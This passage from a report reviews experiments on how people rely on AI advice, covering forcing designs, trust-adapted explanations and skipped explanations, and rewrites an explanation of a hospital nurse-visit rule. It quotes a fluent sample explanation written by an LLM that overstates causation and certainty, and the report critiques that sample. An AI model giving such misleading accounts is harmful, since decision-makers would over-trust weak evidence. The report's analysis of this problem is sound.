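Highlighting reduced people's reliance on good LSAT advice about as much as on bad advice. It would work poorly for a rule-set policy, because an LLM restating Rule 1 can assign high probability to the words even when the evidence for the rule is weak.

Requiring extra effort can backfire. When the answer was hidden for the jars, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Many apparently didn't do it, and they followed good and bad advice equally often.

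### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick decisions so that people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was right on 75% of the meals, suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions. One design made people choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

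The researchers pooled the three designs and compared them with ordinary explanations. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right on all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs helped people resist bad suggestions, but lower accuracy on good suggestions almost cancelled the gain. With a less accurate AI, the same reactions would have produced a clearer benefit.

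The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to choose the first-judgment version over the others. The delay is clearest for the waiting design, which would take an extra ten minutes for 20 patients. People also found the forcing designs more complex.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others on the whole task, which included both finding the ingredient to remove and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the success rate rose from 2% to 11% for people who enjoy such work and from 3% to 6% for others. The two groups had similar gains in finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for the first group and from 9% to 26% for the second.

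Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the recommendation leaves much of the problem unsolved. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, and the group with ordinary advice still followed 56% of the bad LSAT advice. In the dermatology study, accuracy was about the same whether people made their judgment before or after seeing the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence. The choice of question may matter more than the delay. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an LLM's answer can help them notice flawed claims. For example, before a manager approves sending a nurse, the screen could display the question "What would a phone call leave undone?"

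### Adapting explanations to the reader's trust

Some readers reject too much advice and others accept too much, so a single design may not suit both. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, changed the explanation according to how much the reader trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, 30 cases each. They answered alone, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

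The adaptive version showed an argument for the advice when trust was below 5 and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. One test used a real LLM, with 30 laypeople in each group. These results are for cases where people's first answers differed from the LLM's:

| | Same display throughout | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed when trust was low | 34.9% | 55.6% |
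| Wrong advice followed when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

In the other tests, which used a simulated AI, showing the same kind of explanation every time worked less well. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced reliance on wrong advice, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. The explanations also slowed people down, because they had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

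These results are promising, but they come from small groups and probably need a cautious reading. The comparison uses only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed who reached those moments. So random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two groups were alike at those points.

A hospital would also struggle to copy the method because participants learned the right answer after every case, which ward managers never do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's record and people's choices, but couldn't reliably detect when trust was low or high. Asking people how much they trust the AI may not be reliable either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the fact-checking experiment that produced the 0.425 correlation between trust and reliance. But Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within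 each of the three groups, which differed too little in trust and reliance for all these figures to be right.

Low trust can also be justified. Encouraging sceptical people to follow the simulated AI usually helped them because it was right 64% to 71% of the time, but the same encouragement could do harm with an untested policy such as EVOTER's diabetes rules.

Khanna (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, also favours selective explanations but considers physicians' competence and confidence. Competent physicians with appropriate uncertainty lost the most when the AI was wrong (12.4 percentage points), while overconfident novices gained the most overall (9.9 points). Trust alone may therefore be the wrong basis for deciding who needs an explanation.

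### Explanations that people choose not to see

Most of these designs depend on people reading the information they are given. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people do, using real $10,000 loans. Participants acted as loan officers and could choose separately whether to see an AI's risk predictions and an explanation of them. About 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

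When an explanation revealed that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But people whose bonus depended on repayment tended to avoid explanations. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones.

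A second experiment found a more innocent reason, which is that people can fail to see when an explanation would be useful. An AI had classed a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a rating based on the gap would probably be wrong. Yet the amount people would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

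A ward manager could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager knows that a patient's earlier admissions were all for planned treatment. That knowledge is useful only if the manager also knows that Rule 1 chose a nurse because of those admissions. But a manager who feels well informed about the patient may see no need to click on "Why?".

The hospital should therefore put the most important facts beside the recommendation, where nobody has to request them, although people can still ignore text on the main screen. A doctor under pressure to reduce readmissions might prefer not to open a detail like the condition about Hispanic patients in the diabetes policy. The hospital should also give someone other than the ward manager the job of checking for unfair rules.

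### Rewriting the explanation of Rule 1

Take the earlier example in which 18 of 20 patients stayed out of hospital after getting a nurse, and suppose that no other past patients met the conditions of Rule 1. The policy now recommends a nurse for the woman of 70 who lives alone and has three earlier admissions. An LLM might write:

> Older patients who keep returning to hospital do best when a nurse visits them in their first weeks at home. Our records show that nurse visits keep nine in ten of these patients out of hospital. We therefore recommend a nurse visit, which will give her the support she needs to stay well.

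This is pleasant to read but wrong in several ways. "Older" and "keep returning" make both thresholds vague. "Do best" implies a comparison that nobody has made, and "keep" implies that every patient who stayed at home did so because of the nurse. "Nine in ten" leaves out how few patients there were, and the last sentence presents a result as guaranteed.

Here is a more careful version:

> The policy sends a nurse to every patient who is 65 or over (she is 70) and has two or more earlier admissions (she has three). Only 20 past patients met both conditions. All 20 got a nurse, and 18 stayed out of hospital for 30 days. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%. Nobody knows whether a telephone call or a letter would work as well, because the hospital has not tried either with such patients. Her age and admissions can be checked against her record. Another action may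 be worth considering if her earlier admissions were planned, for example for a course of treatment, because the rule counts planned and emergency admissions alike.

The first sentence does not use "because", since readers could take that word as a claim about what causes readmissions. A round-trip check could confirm that sentence, but a person would have to check the rest against the hospital's records.

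The experiments support some parts of the new version better than others:

| Element | Backing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule with her details | Partial | Rules slightly improved understanding in the insulin experiment, but not decisions |
| Number of past patients | Only reasonable | None of the experiments tested this |
| Range from 70% to 97% | Partial | Stated uncertainty raised accuracy slightly, but a range did no better than a single figure |
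| Untested alternatives | Only reasonable | None of the experiments tested this |
| Reminder to check the record | Weak | A general disclaimer helped in one task out of two |
| Reason to choose another action | Partial | Reasons against the advice helped people with high trust, but less so when they appeared every time |

The recommendation includes the "only reasonable" elements because it would be misleading without them. A manager can't weigh evidence that nobody mentions, but mentioning it may not be enough to change a decision.

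The hospital could also ask managers for their own choice before showing the text, though this would take time and might lead them to reject some good recommendations. It should test the whole display before using it. The careful version is more than twice as long as the fluent one, and in the trivia experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot wrong answers. If managers who read the careful version become more confident about sending nurses but no better at noticing planned admissions, a shorter version with just the rule and the count of 18 out of 20 might serve them better.
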